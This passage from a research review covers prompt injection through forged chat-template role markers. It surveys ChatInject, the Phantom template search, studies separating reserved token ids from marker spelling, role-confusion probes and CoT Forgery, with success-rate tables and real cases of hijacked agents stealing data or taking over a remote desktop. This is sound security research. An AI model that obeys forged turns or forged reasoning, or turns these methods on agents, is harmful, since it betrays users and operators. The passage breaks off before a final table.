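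The attack also worked on public services. Llama 3.1 405B on the chatbot platform Poe complied with 14 percent of requests made directly and 94 percent of those made with MetaBreak. The attacker must know the model's markers, so this method could not be used against chatbots built on closed models.

### When the caller can write the assistant's words

A caller doesn't need to forge a token if the service accepts messages written in the assistant's name. Developers usually reach hosted models through an interface like OpenAI's Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages with a role for each. A program that continues a conversation has to send back the model's earlier replies, so the interface accepts messages labeled "assistant". The caller assigns that label and can put it on text the model never wrote.

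In answer-prefix injection, an attacker puts the start of a compliant answer under the assistant label, and the server surrounds it with genuine markers. If the server leaves the last assistant message open, the model continues it. If the server closes that message and opens a new one, the attacker has the same difficulty as on a chatbot platform and can get around it with the same pattern of consecutive assistant messages.

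Zhu and colleagues used this route to attack two closed models without knowing their markers. The success rate rose from 23 to 56 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 24 to 59 percent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. PAP succeeded more often on GPT-4.1 (68 percent) and less often on Claude (38 percent). Stripping special tokens from user input doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's text doesn't contain any.

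An older kind of interface took a single string and returned its continuation, which let the caller leave out the template. Zhu and colleagues report that most mainstream platforms have deprecated it in favor of role-labeled messages. This change rules out format mismatch, which needs control of the template, but it doesn't rule out answer-prefix injection, which uses role-labeled messages. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues likewise could not remove the template through the interfaces of Gemini and Claude, but they still made message overflow work on both.

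### Forged turns in tool results

Forged turns are more dangerous when they come from a third party, because the innocent user may never see the text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a banking agent whose user asks for the total spending in March 2022. The agent fetches the list of transactions, and the subject line of one contains an instruction to change the user's password. When the instruction is plain text, the agent points out the inappropriate request and reports the total. In the forged version, the subject line ends the tool result, opens a system turn with an order to obey what follows, and then opens a user turn with the instruction, and the agent changes the password.

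Their experiment compared two kinds of content, each in two formats. The content was either an instruction with an order to disregard everything before it, or a whole conversation that led up to the instruction. The format was either plain text or the target model's own chat template. The words were the same in both formats, so any difference in success between formats came from the template's markers.

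The forged conversation is meant to bring gradual persuasion into a setting where the attacker gets only one message. GPT-4.1 wrote seven turns for each malicious instruction, and the researchers checked them by hand. In these turns, a fake user explains why an extra task is necessary and breaks it into innocent-looking steps, and a fake assistant agrees to carry them out. Even the plain version labels each line with the speaker's role in ordinary words, so it also crudely imitates a dialogue.

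They tested six open models on InjecAgent and on three of AgentDojo's settings: Slack, travel booking and banking. The attacker could write only in the tool result and did not know what the user had asked for. The table shows the attack success rates on AgentDojo in percent.

| Model | Instruction, plain | Instruction, forged turns | Conversation, plain | Conversation, forged turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
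| Qwen3 235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Average | 5.18 | 32.05 | 19.97 | 38.97 |

Placing the plain instruction in forged turns raised its success rate on every model. The average rose from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent, where the forged conversation reached 52.33 percent. The effect was clearest in gpt-oss, which almost never obeyed the plain instruction on AgentDojo but obeyed the same words in forged turns about half the time.

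The conversation had less consistent effects. On Qwen3, the plain conversation worked better than the bare instruction in forged turns, so persuasion and a rough imitation of dialogue did more than genuine markers. On AgentDojo, Llama 4 and Kimi K2 were less likely to follow the forged conversation than the forged instruction. Adding turns did not raise the success rate, but it made the agents less likely to finish the user's task. Among persuasive techniques, time pressure and social punishment worked better than negotiation.

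Adding a forged tool call after the forged instruction strengthened the attack on most models. On AgentDojo, it raised the attack's success rate from 55 to 69 percent on Qwen3 and from 29 to 44 percent on Kimi K2, though gpt-oss became slightly more resistant. Adding forged reasoning also strengthened the attack on several models.

Hijacked agents often failed to complete their users' tasks. Qwen3 completed 81 percent of these tasks without any attack, 51 percent with a plain injection in the tool result, and 28 percent with forged turns. GLM-4.5's completion rate fell less, from 86 percent without an attack to 68 percent with forged turns. Almost any injection disrupted gpt-oss. Its completion rate dropped from 67 percent to about 20 percent even when the plain instruction failed to hijack the agent, because it made unnecessary tool calls and stopped early.

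Chang and colleagues suggest that explicit role markers give forged text more authority. They point to Grok-2, whose template has only light separators. Forged turns raised its attack success rate on InjecAgent only slightly, from 16.5 to 17.7 percent. But forged turns tripled the same model's rate on AgentDojo, so the template's design can be only part of the explanation.

They also measured how attention at the last input token was divided between the user's instruction and the attacker's. Adding the template raised the attacker's share from 47 to 54 percent in Qwen3 and from 49 to 68 percent in gpt-oss. This shows that the markers direct the model's attention toward the injected text. It does not show whether the model treats that text as the user's, since a model can also attend closely to text it classifies as suspicious.

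### Using another model's template

An attacker who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know which model will read it, so Chang and colleagues tested each model's template on the other models. Another model's template usually worked much less well than the target's own. On InjecAgent, attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded 57 percent of the time with its own template and no more than 0.3 percent of the time with any other. Against Llama 4, every other model's template did worse than plain text, perhaps because the unfamiliar markers made the injection easier to recognize.

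Templates transferred better between some pairs of models. Kimi K2's template succeeded on Qwen3 in 47 percent of the AgentDojo cases, against 55 percent for Qwen3's own. To test whether similar role markers explained this, the researchers ran each family's markers through a smaller model related to the target and compared the resulting vectors. The closer a foreign template was to the native one, the more often it worked. Replacing the characters in a model's own markers with look-alikes from other alphabets made them very different from the originals by this measure, and the success rate on gpt-oss dropped from 51 to 0.3 percent, the same as for plain text.

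Three closed models were vulnerable to templates borrowed from open ones. On AgentDojo, the most effective template for each came from an open relative. Plain injections succeeded against GPT-4o in 6 percent of cases, and those in gpt-oss's format in 40 percent. Grok-2's format raised the rate for Grok-3 from 8 to 37 percent, but Gemma 3's raised it for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8 to 10 percent. Chang and colleagues infer that closed models have templates much like those of their open relatives. However, a high success rate is at best weak evidence of what a hidden template looks like, because on InjecAgent the most effective format did not always come from a relative. Qwen3's format worked better on GPT-4o than gpt-oss's did, and Grok-3 was most vulnerable to Gemma's, which succeeded in 51 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for Grok-2's.

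An attacker can also put the markers of several model families around the same instruction instead of choosing one. On the three models tested, this mixture worked better than plain text and gave more consistent results than a template picked at random. It worked best when the most similar template came first.

### Automated search for templates

An attacker who borrows a template has to guess whether a closed model will accept it. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guessing with a search system called Phantom. Each candidate combines a false end to the tool call, a false assistant reply and a false user request.

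The search began with 78 published templates. Language models rewrote them into 3,833 distinct versions, and small changes to individual characters expanded the collection to more than 20,000. A small model then learned to compress each template into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the template from that list. Similar templates get similar numbers, so an optimizer could search over these compact lists instead of the text itself. It chose each new candidate based on the scores of earlier ones, for up to 100 rounds.

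Deng and colleagues scored each candidate without hijacking anything by telling the target model to number its replies. After its first reply, the model received a document containing a forged turn that made it look as if reply number two had already happened. The model would number its next reply three if it had accepted the forgery as part of the conversation, and two if it had not. This tests the mechanism more cleanly than most attack success rates do, because the model has no reason to refuse the task.

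In AgentDojo, Phantom's templates succeeded in 79.76 percent of cases on average. Deng and colleagues report this figure for seven closed agents built on models from the GPT-4, Qwen and Gemini series, although their evaluation also covered the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The official template of a related open model, used without any search, succeeded in 54.09 percent of cases, so the search added about 26 percentage points. Plain-language injection succeeded in 39.86 percent and ChatInject in 38.46 percent.

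ChatInject's original plain-text baseline was an order to ignore all earlier instructions, which modern models mostly disregard. Deng and colleagues used the strongest of five plain-language attacks, and it did as well as ChatInject. The two studies used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the weak baseline probably accounts for part of the original gap between 5 and 32 percent, alongside the effect of the forged turns.

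Better models were often easier to hijack. Phantom succeeded more often on GPT-4.1 than on the older GPT-4o. In the most complex setting, an office workspace, it also did better on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max than on their lighter counterparts. Gemini 3 Flash resisted plain-language injection better than its predecessor but was more vulnerable to forged templates. Models that obey the user more reliably are apparently also more likely to obey a forged user turn, but this comparison covers only a handful of models and is weak evidence about those released since.

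In the workspace setting, GPT-4.1 completed the user's own task in only 18 percent of runs under Phantom, compared with 92 percent under ChatInject, which rarely diverted it. A user who gets no answer may suspect that something is wrong, but the agent may already have acted by then. Phantom's templates also do not depend entirely on genuine markers. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the attack still worked when the markers were split into ordinary characters.

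Deng and colleagues then assessed 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and identified over 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. They hid the forged templates in web pages, image metadata and source code. The consequences included theft of private data, execution of the attacker's commands, and loops of tool calls that used up resources. Agents can share a flaw, and one agent can have several, so the share of agents that were vulnerable can't be calculated from this count.

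Some of the flaws were in widely used components. OpenHands and AutoGen, two open-source frameworks for building agents, can fetch web pages through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The fetching services passed pages to the model without removing forged markers, so any agent that used them had the same weakness.

The most serious case involved Agentbay, an agent on Alibaba Cloud that carries out instructions on a remote desktop. The researchers placed a forged template in the comments under public web pages. When the agent visited one of these pages to summarize it, the comment redirected the agent and gave the attacker full control of the desktop. The provider confirmed the vulnerability after the researchers reported it.

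## How much of the attack's power lies in the reserved token itself?

Most experiments with forged markers change the marker's characters and its reserved id at the same time. Zhan and colleagues point to a test in which Chang and colleagues rewrote Qwen3's markers in look-alike letters from other alphabets. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent, the same rate as for the plain instruction. But the new letters changed both the text and the ids, so either change could explain the drop.

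The answer matters to anyone who runs a model, because a tokenizer setting can remove the reserved id without changing the content, while removing the characters changes the data the agent was asked to read.

### Identical text, different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the token ids. They could do this because each marker string has two encodings and because they ran the models on their own server, where they could supply ids directly. The method is limited to open models because, when a commercial service accepts only text, the provider chooses the ids.

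The researchers took their cases from InjecAgent, which counts a call to the attacker's tool as a success. In "direct harm" cases, the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases, the attacker wants it to send out the user's data. The forged block closed the tool result, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and opened a user turn. They ran 400 cases of each type under four conditions.

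| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | Normal encoding |
| Split | Ordinary subwords | Normal encoding |
| Matched | Reserved ids | Some ordinary words cut into extra pieces, until the prompt is as long as under Split |
| Plaintext | None; plain words label the roles | Normal encoding |

The prompts under Reserved, Split and Matched decode to exactly the same text.

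Matched is there because splitting a marker does two things. It removes the reserved id, and it lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens depending on the model. Earlier work had shown that an unusual division of the same text can change a model's behavior, so a drop from Reserved to Split might have nothing to do with the reserved id. Matched adds the same number of tokens but leaves the markers whole. The difference between the two success rates is the identity gap:

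Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

If this comparison is biased, it probably understates the effect, because Matched cuts words into pieces the tokenizer would never produce, while Split uses the normal encoding of the marker's characters.

### What removing the id does

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the forged turn succeeded in 98.2 percent of cases under Reserved. Adding 31 to 33 tokens elsewhere in the tool result, as Matched does, made almost no difference, with a rate of 97.8 percent. Under Split, the rate was 39.7 percent. The identity gap between Matched and Split is 58.2 points, calculated from the unrounded rates. In the sample of 400, the forged turn therefore succeeded in about 233 more cases under Matched than under Split.

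The plain injection succeeded in 51.6 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than Split. An attacker whose markers reach this model as ordinary text would do better to leave them out.

The table gives the success rates for all four model families in percent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
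| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
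| | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, removing the reserved ids lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points. On Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points for direct harm and indistinguishable from zero for data stealing. The split markers still worked far better than plain text on Qwen3-8B, so this model evidently responds to a marker's spelling.

A further test supports that reading. Zhan and colleagues capitalized the first letter of each split marker, which changes the spelling but not the number of tokens. The success rate fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points on the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B. The identity gap for direct harm on Qwen3-32B was 18 points, so the token id matters more there than in Qwen3-8B, though still much less than in the other model families.

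The large gaps persisted in several checks. Split disturbs the text at the marker, whereas Matched puts its extra tokens near the start of the tool result. Moving those tokens next to the marker changed the gaps little, except on Llama-3.1, where placing them just after the marker reduced the direct-harm gap from 58 to 44 points. Switching the forged role from system to user changed the gap by no more than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, so on these models the id seems to matter because it signals a new turn, whichever role the turn names.

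The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks, averaging 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks. This is partly because the attack succeeds less often there, which leaves fewer points to lose. On the banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1 from 19.1 to 6.7 percent. That is only 12 points, but it removes about two-thirds of the successes, slightly more than in the InjecAgent cases. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was 27 points for travel tasks but only 2 for banking.

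### Swapping the vectors

A reserved id affects the model only through its input vector, so Zhan and colleagues tested which vectors could have the same effect as the marker's. They kept every token of the Reserved prompt in place and replaced only the vector at each marker's position. The table gives the direct-harm success rates in percent, with Split for comparison.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
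|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of the vectors of its subwords | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| A different reserved token | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| *Split: several subwords, no swap* | *39.8* | *78.2* |

On Llama-3.1, averaging the subword vectors recovered only part of the attack's effect, so compressing the marker's spelling into one position isn't enough. The vector of a different reserved token, which normally marks a call to a built-in tool, worked almost as well as the original. So did the vector of the nearest ordinary token, which has no official role. The attack's power on this model depends on using a vector from a certain region of the vector space, and the reserved id is the usual way to supply one, but not the only way.

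The Qwen3-8B column says less. Split and Reserved are only six points apart in this experiment, so a swap had little to restore. The nearest ordinary token recovered none of the difference, but the definition of "nearest" may be to blame. Zhan and colleagues ranked tokens by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors *u* and *v* and ignores their lengths:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

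In earlier work on replacing filtered markers, Zhu and colleagues found cosine similarity unreliable for special tokens. In most of the models they examined, ordinary tokens have much longer vectors than special tokens, so an ordinary token's vector can point in the same direction as a special token's and still be far from it. Substitutes chosen by cosine similarity worked in Gemma 2 but not in Qwen 2.5. Choosing by the distance ‖*u* − *v*‖, which takes length into account, gave better substitutes. Zhan and colleagues didn't repeat the swap on Qwen3-8B with a token chosen by distance.

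An attacker can send only text, so they can't perform these swaps, which change the numbers inside the model. But they can type an ordinary word whose vector lies near a marker's. Zhan and colleagues searched for such words and found them for three of the four families.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

The effect of a marker's vector could come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. To test this, Zhan and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Seed-OSS-36B. Base models don't end their turns, so comparing the number of tool calls in their output would be unfair. Instead, they supplied the beginning of a tool call and read the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities for each possible next token. They subtracted the logit for the user's tool from the logit for the attacker's tool and compared this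 difference under Matched and Split.

The reserved marker made the attacker's tool meaningfully more likely than the split marker did in all three tuned models, but in none of the base models. The identity gap, in logits, rose from 0.15 in the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to 7.82 in the tuned version, from −0.46 to 0.68 in Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 in Seed-OSS-36B. A negative gap means the reserved marker made the attacker's tool less likely than the split marker did.

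The direction of the gaps is consistent, but their sizes are hard to interpret. Seed-OSS-36B's gap of 0.33 logits multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool by only about 1.4, although the model had one of the largest gaps in actual attacks. The logit gap may be small because the researchers began every tool call in Qwen3's format, which Seed-OSS does not use.

Reasoning also affects how much the id matters. Qwen3-8B normally writes a reasoning block before it acts. With reasoning switched off, its direct-harm gap grew from 8 to 50 points. The attack with reserved ids succeeded slightly more often, while success under Split fell from 75 to 36 percent. When Split failed, the model mostly called no tool at all rather than returning to the user's tool. It called no tool in 64 percent of Split cases without reasoning and 25 percent with it. The gap on Qwen3-32B roughly doubled, from 18 to 35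 points. On GLM-4.5 it barely changed, because the split markers already failed in nearly nine cases out of ten.

Zhan and colleagues attribute these results to chat training, where reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries. The markers' vectors therefore become a learned signal that a new turn containing instructions has begun. A forged marker with the same vector triggers the same response without any reasoning. Subwords don't carry this signal, so the model has to infer from the text that a turn has begun, often by reasoning about it.

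This account fits the main findings, including the puzzling one that reasoning helps the attacker. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Qwen-Flash, a hosted model, where switching on reasoning made their own attack more successful in three of four settings and plain-language injection more successful in all four. However, the vector swaps suggest that the signal is less specific than the account implies. On Qwen3-8B, the vector for the end-of-text token, which doesn't open a turn, stood in for both opening and closing markers. The model may be responding to any kind of boundary and inferring the rest from the role names, which remained in place.

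### The dispute over Phantom's null result

Seven months before this study, Deng and colleagues made nearly the same comparison in their paper on Phantom and found no effect. They used cases on Qwen3-8B in which Phantom's template succeeded and a plain injection failed. Splitting each role marker into single characters lowered the probability of the target tool call from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Replacing the angle brackets around the markers with their HTML codes lowered it to 46.29 percent, and deleting the brackets to 0.05 percent. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax, not on particular special tokens.

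Zhan and colleagues reply that the measure was saturated, so it could barely fall. They selected cases from their own data in the same way, forced the model to start a tool call, and measured the probability of the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into characters lowered this probability from 99.998 to 99.860 percent, which closely reproduces the null result. On Llama-3.1, the same procedure lowered it from 95.5 to 55.7 percent. When they counted successful attacks on Qwen3-8B instead, the character split lowered the attack success rate by 54 points.

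A probability this close to 100 percent can hide a real change. On Qwen3-8B, the share left for other tools rose about seventyfold, from 0.002 to 0.14 percent, though it remained tiny. Forcing the start of a call hides even more, because the test then measures only which tool the model would name, not whether it would have made a call. Qwen3-8B's most common failure under Split without reasoning was making no call.

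The reply is convincing about the measure but does not settle what happens with Phantom's own templates. The replication may have measured something slightly different, since Deng and colleagues describe their figure both as the probability of the target call and as the probability of the token that opens a call. Zhan and colleagues also tried a second forged block that follows the same sequence as Phantom, in which a false assistant message reports success before a false user turn gives the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded in about 94 percent of cases whether the markers had reserved ids or were split into subwords, so there was no identity gap even in the count of successful attacks. With a third block, which ended in a false promise by the assistant to comply, the gap on the same model was 19 points. On Llama-3.1, the gap was between 55 and 62 points for all three blocks.

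The two groups therefore agree on more than the dispute suggests. On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's power comes from the text of the markers, as Deng and colleagues found, but they were wrong to generalize from that model. They don't appear to have published a response.

### When the text alone is enough

The reserved token's effect depends heavily on the setting. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) put the forged turn in a user message instead of a tool result. Five open models had to classify a text or answer questions about it, and an instruction at the end of the text told them to output a fixed string. With no markers, the injection succeeded in 62.4 percent of cases on average. Markers encoded as ordinary text raised this to 92.8 percent, and reserved ids raised it to 99.9 percent. The markers added 30.4 points as ordinary text, and the reserved ids added only 7.1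 more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reserved ids added 0.3 points, compared with more than 50 in the tests by Zhan and colleagues.

The results are compatible, because a user message already has the authority that a forged turn is meant to provide. Split markers alone raised the success rate on Llama-3.1 to 99.7 percent, leaving almost no room for a further rise. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table gives the success rates, in percent, with that sentence in place.

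| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers with reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the added sentence stopped nearly every plain injection but almost no forged turns with reserved ids. The reserved id made a difference of 48 points on Llama-3.1 and 76 on Ministral. It had little effect on gpt-oss-20b, which ignored the added sentence, or on Gemma, which followed it in nearly every case. The reserved id matters most when a model can resist a plain injected instruction but still follows one marked with its own reserved tokens.

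Reserved ids can also make an attack less effective. When Yang and colleagues forged a system turn inside the user message, without the protective sentence, the attack succeeded in 46.9 percent of cases with reserved ids and 68.0 percent without them. The likely reason is that real markers move the instruction out of the user's message, while split markers leave it there, and these models were more likely to follow the user's instructions.

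Neither experiment covers closed models. Edelman and colleagues, whose imitation markers also worked on closed models, dispute that markers without reserved ids make a weak attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, go further and argue that a model infers roles from the style of the text, with the markers providing "no reliable latent boundary". This is hard to reconcile with the results on Llama-3.1, where identical text succeeded in 98 or 40 percent of cases depending only on its encoding, but it describes Qwen3-8B better.

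## How do models decide who is speaking, and why does look-alike text fool them?

Imitation markers made of ordinary text fooled every model that Edelman and colleagues tested. They could not fool a model that identified the speaker by finding the last genuine marker and reading the role name after it, which is a reliable method.

One explanation is that role markers and writing style nearly always match in the training data. In ordinary conversations, text after a user marker also sounds like a user, for example because it is a short request, and text after a tool marker often looks like structured data. A model can identify the speaker in nearly all of this data from either the marker or the style, so training does little to favor the marker, even though it is the reliable cue. The two cues conflict only when someone puts user-like text in a tool result.

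### Measuring which role a model perceives

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell make the strongest case that models infer the speaker from how a text sounds. They call the resulting error role confusion and measure it with role probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary text and put each passage inside the markers for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the assistant and a tool in turn. They trained the probe to tell which markers surrounded the passage. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only what the markers do to the activations. A probe trained on real conversations could not separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the style, because each role's markers nearly always appear with that role's style.

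The probe gives each token a probability for every role. The researchers call the probability of "user" a token's Userness and the probability of "reasoning" its CoTness, after "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.

The researchers first applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 percent with the correct markers and 83 percent without any markers. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning's CoTness was again 85 percent, and its Userness was only 2 percent. Text that sounded like reasoning produced about the same internal signal regardless of how it was marked.

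The pattern held for 200 conversations on four open models. User messages inside tool markers had a Userness of 76 to 88 percent, and their probability of "tool" never exceeded 20 percent. The markers had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the Userness of these messages fell from 99.7 percent inside user markers to 87.6 percent inside tool markers.

### Forged reasoning

If style determines the perceived role, an attacker should be able to pass off text as the model's own reasoning without forging any markers. CoT Forgery does this by using another language model to write a short piece of reasoning, in the target's style, that concludes a forbidden request is allowed. The attacker then adds this text to a user message or a web page.

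Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. Attacks that added forged reasoning to the request succeeded in 60 percent of cases on average, while direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded in at most 4 percent. The forged-reasoning attacks succeeded in 17 to 52 percent of cases on the GPT-5 series and in more than 80 percent on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. In a second test, an agent was asked to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 26 percent of cases on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 percent on the other models. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model.

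A persuasive argument might work even if the model isn't confused about its source, so the researchers varied the argument and the style separately. Style evidently mattered far more than the quality of the argument. Absurd arguments, such as one that allows drug synthesis because the user is wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones. Rewriting the same arguments in ordinary prose reduced success from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out the fragmentary syntax alone cut the success rate by 35 points, and replacing the phrase "The user" cut it by 19.

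The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 forgeries and plain rewrites, success rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90 percent in the group with the highest. Some of this rise reflects the difference between forgeries and rewrites. A test on agents avoids that problem by keeping the malicious command fixed and varying only the text around it. Some of the 212 wrappers labeled the command as the user's in plain words, and others imitated other models' chat headers. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2 percent at the lowest Userness to 70 percent at the highest.

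The researchers measured Userness before the model replied, so the attack's success can't have caused the high scores. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the wrapper named. But a wrapper could raise the score and the model's compliance separately, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that confusion causes the attack to succeed.

### Combining false content and false structure

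The wrappers show that attackers can forge other cues besides style. Edelman and colleagues divide the cues into content (a message's style and meaning) and structure (the markers and formatting around it). Their attack falsifies both by using forged turns in which the request is worded as the user would word it.

They tested it on random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace. In the control condition, the real user made the attacker's request after the agent had finished the user's own task. In the injection condition, the same request came from a forged turn inside a tool result. The ratio of the two success rates shows how nearly the forged user matched the real one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, carried out 34.8 percent of the requests for the real user and 22.0 percent for the forged one:

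22.0 / 34.8 ≈ 0.63

The forged user was therefore about 63 percent as effective as the real one. The table gives all figures in percent, with ratios calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Injection-to-control ratio | Forged user | Real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
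| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |

Four of the six models obeyed the forged user almost as often as the real one. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100, but the excess is within the margin of error. The ratio compares only totals, so a value near 100 doesn't necessarily mean that a model carried out the same requests in both conditions.

These results are hard to interpret because the control rates were low, meaning the models often failed to carry out a request for the real user too. In the researchers' simpler testbed, where the user's and the attacker's tasks come from the same pool, every model completed over 95 percent of its tasks when there was no attack. The forged turn succeeded 100 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and over 98 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded only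 72.5 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model showed almost no resistance in AgentDojo.

Both tests assume that the attacker can insert any text into a tool result and that the software doesn't escape any characters, though real tools often do. With AgentDojo's default format, which escapes tool output, the attack on GPT-5.4 still reached 87 percent of the control rate, but Edelman and colleagues couldn't make it work on Claude Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the attack reached 83 percent of the control rate on GPT-5.4 and 84 percent on Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore changes which attacks work but doesn't reliably stop them.

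### Who said what?

An agent that obeys a forged turn may have misjudged who was speaking, or it may have failed for another reason. To isolate the first error, Edelman and colleagues built a test called "Who Said What", in which they gave models a finished conversation and asked whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result.

One version misleads through content, by joining several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message without markers between them, so that part of the text sounds like a different speaker. The other misleads through structure, by filling every message with random web text, which gives no clue to who is speaking, and adding imitation markers in the style that worked best on each model.

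Both versions often fooled the models, but the effect varied by model. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content. These differences may not be stable, because the results depended on the exact wording of the question.

The structure test counts against the view that style alone determines the perceived role, since imitation markers misled models when style carried no information. The content test supports Ye and colleagues' broader claim that cues under an attacker's control can override the real markers. The models' answers also appear to be related to their behavior, since in a separate check on two open models, the model misattributed part of a tool result only when that part was an injection that had fooled it.

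### A two-layer model of the error

To see how training could produce these errors, Edelman and colleagues built a two-layer transformer and a small artificial language. In this language, the tokens in user and tool messages come from different distributions, which stand in for differences in content. The assistant's correct response depends on whether the previous message came from the user or a tool.

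They also worked out by hand how such a model could follow three rules. The table shows how each rule performs when a message contains misleading content, imitation markers or both.

| Rule for finding the speaker | No attack | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Read the role after the latest marker, real or imitation | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
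| Read the role after the latest real marker | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The two marker rules differ in a single number. In the hand-built model, the first layer notes which tokens directly follow a marker. The second layer then chooses the position *j* with the highest score, which in slightly simplified notation is

score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ + η*b*ⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *a*ⱼ is 1 if it follows a real marker, and *b*ⱼ is 1 if it follows an imitation. The term κ*j* favors later positions, and β is large enough that a role name after a marker outweighs a later token that lacks one of these features. If η is 0, imitations don't count, and the model identifies the speaker correctly. If η is 1, an imitation counts as much as a real marker.

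In a conversation without imitations, *b*ⱼ is always 0. η then has no effect on the output, so training on such conversations can't correct it. The same is true of training on attacks that use only misleading content.

The trained models behaved much as this argument suggests. The researchers first trained them on unmarked text and some conversations with imitation markers, since web text also contains informal dialogue formats. They then trained the models on conversations with real markers. After this stage, the models judged who was speaking by content, and imitation markers without misleading content had almost no effect. Next, the researchers trained them to resist misleading content. The models learned to do this by attending to markers, but they didn't distinguish real markers from imitations. Imitation markers alone now fooled them, and imitation markers combined with misleading content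 still did.

Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training must lead to this result, and a large model could learn many more rules. They therefore repeated the last step on Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of attack had completely fooled in "Who Said What". They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on imitation markers, then tested both on attacks left out of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

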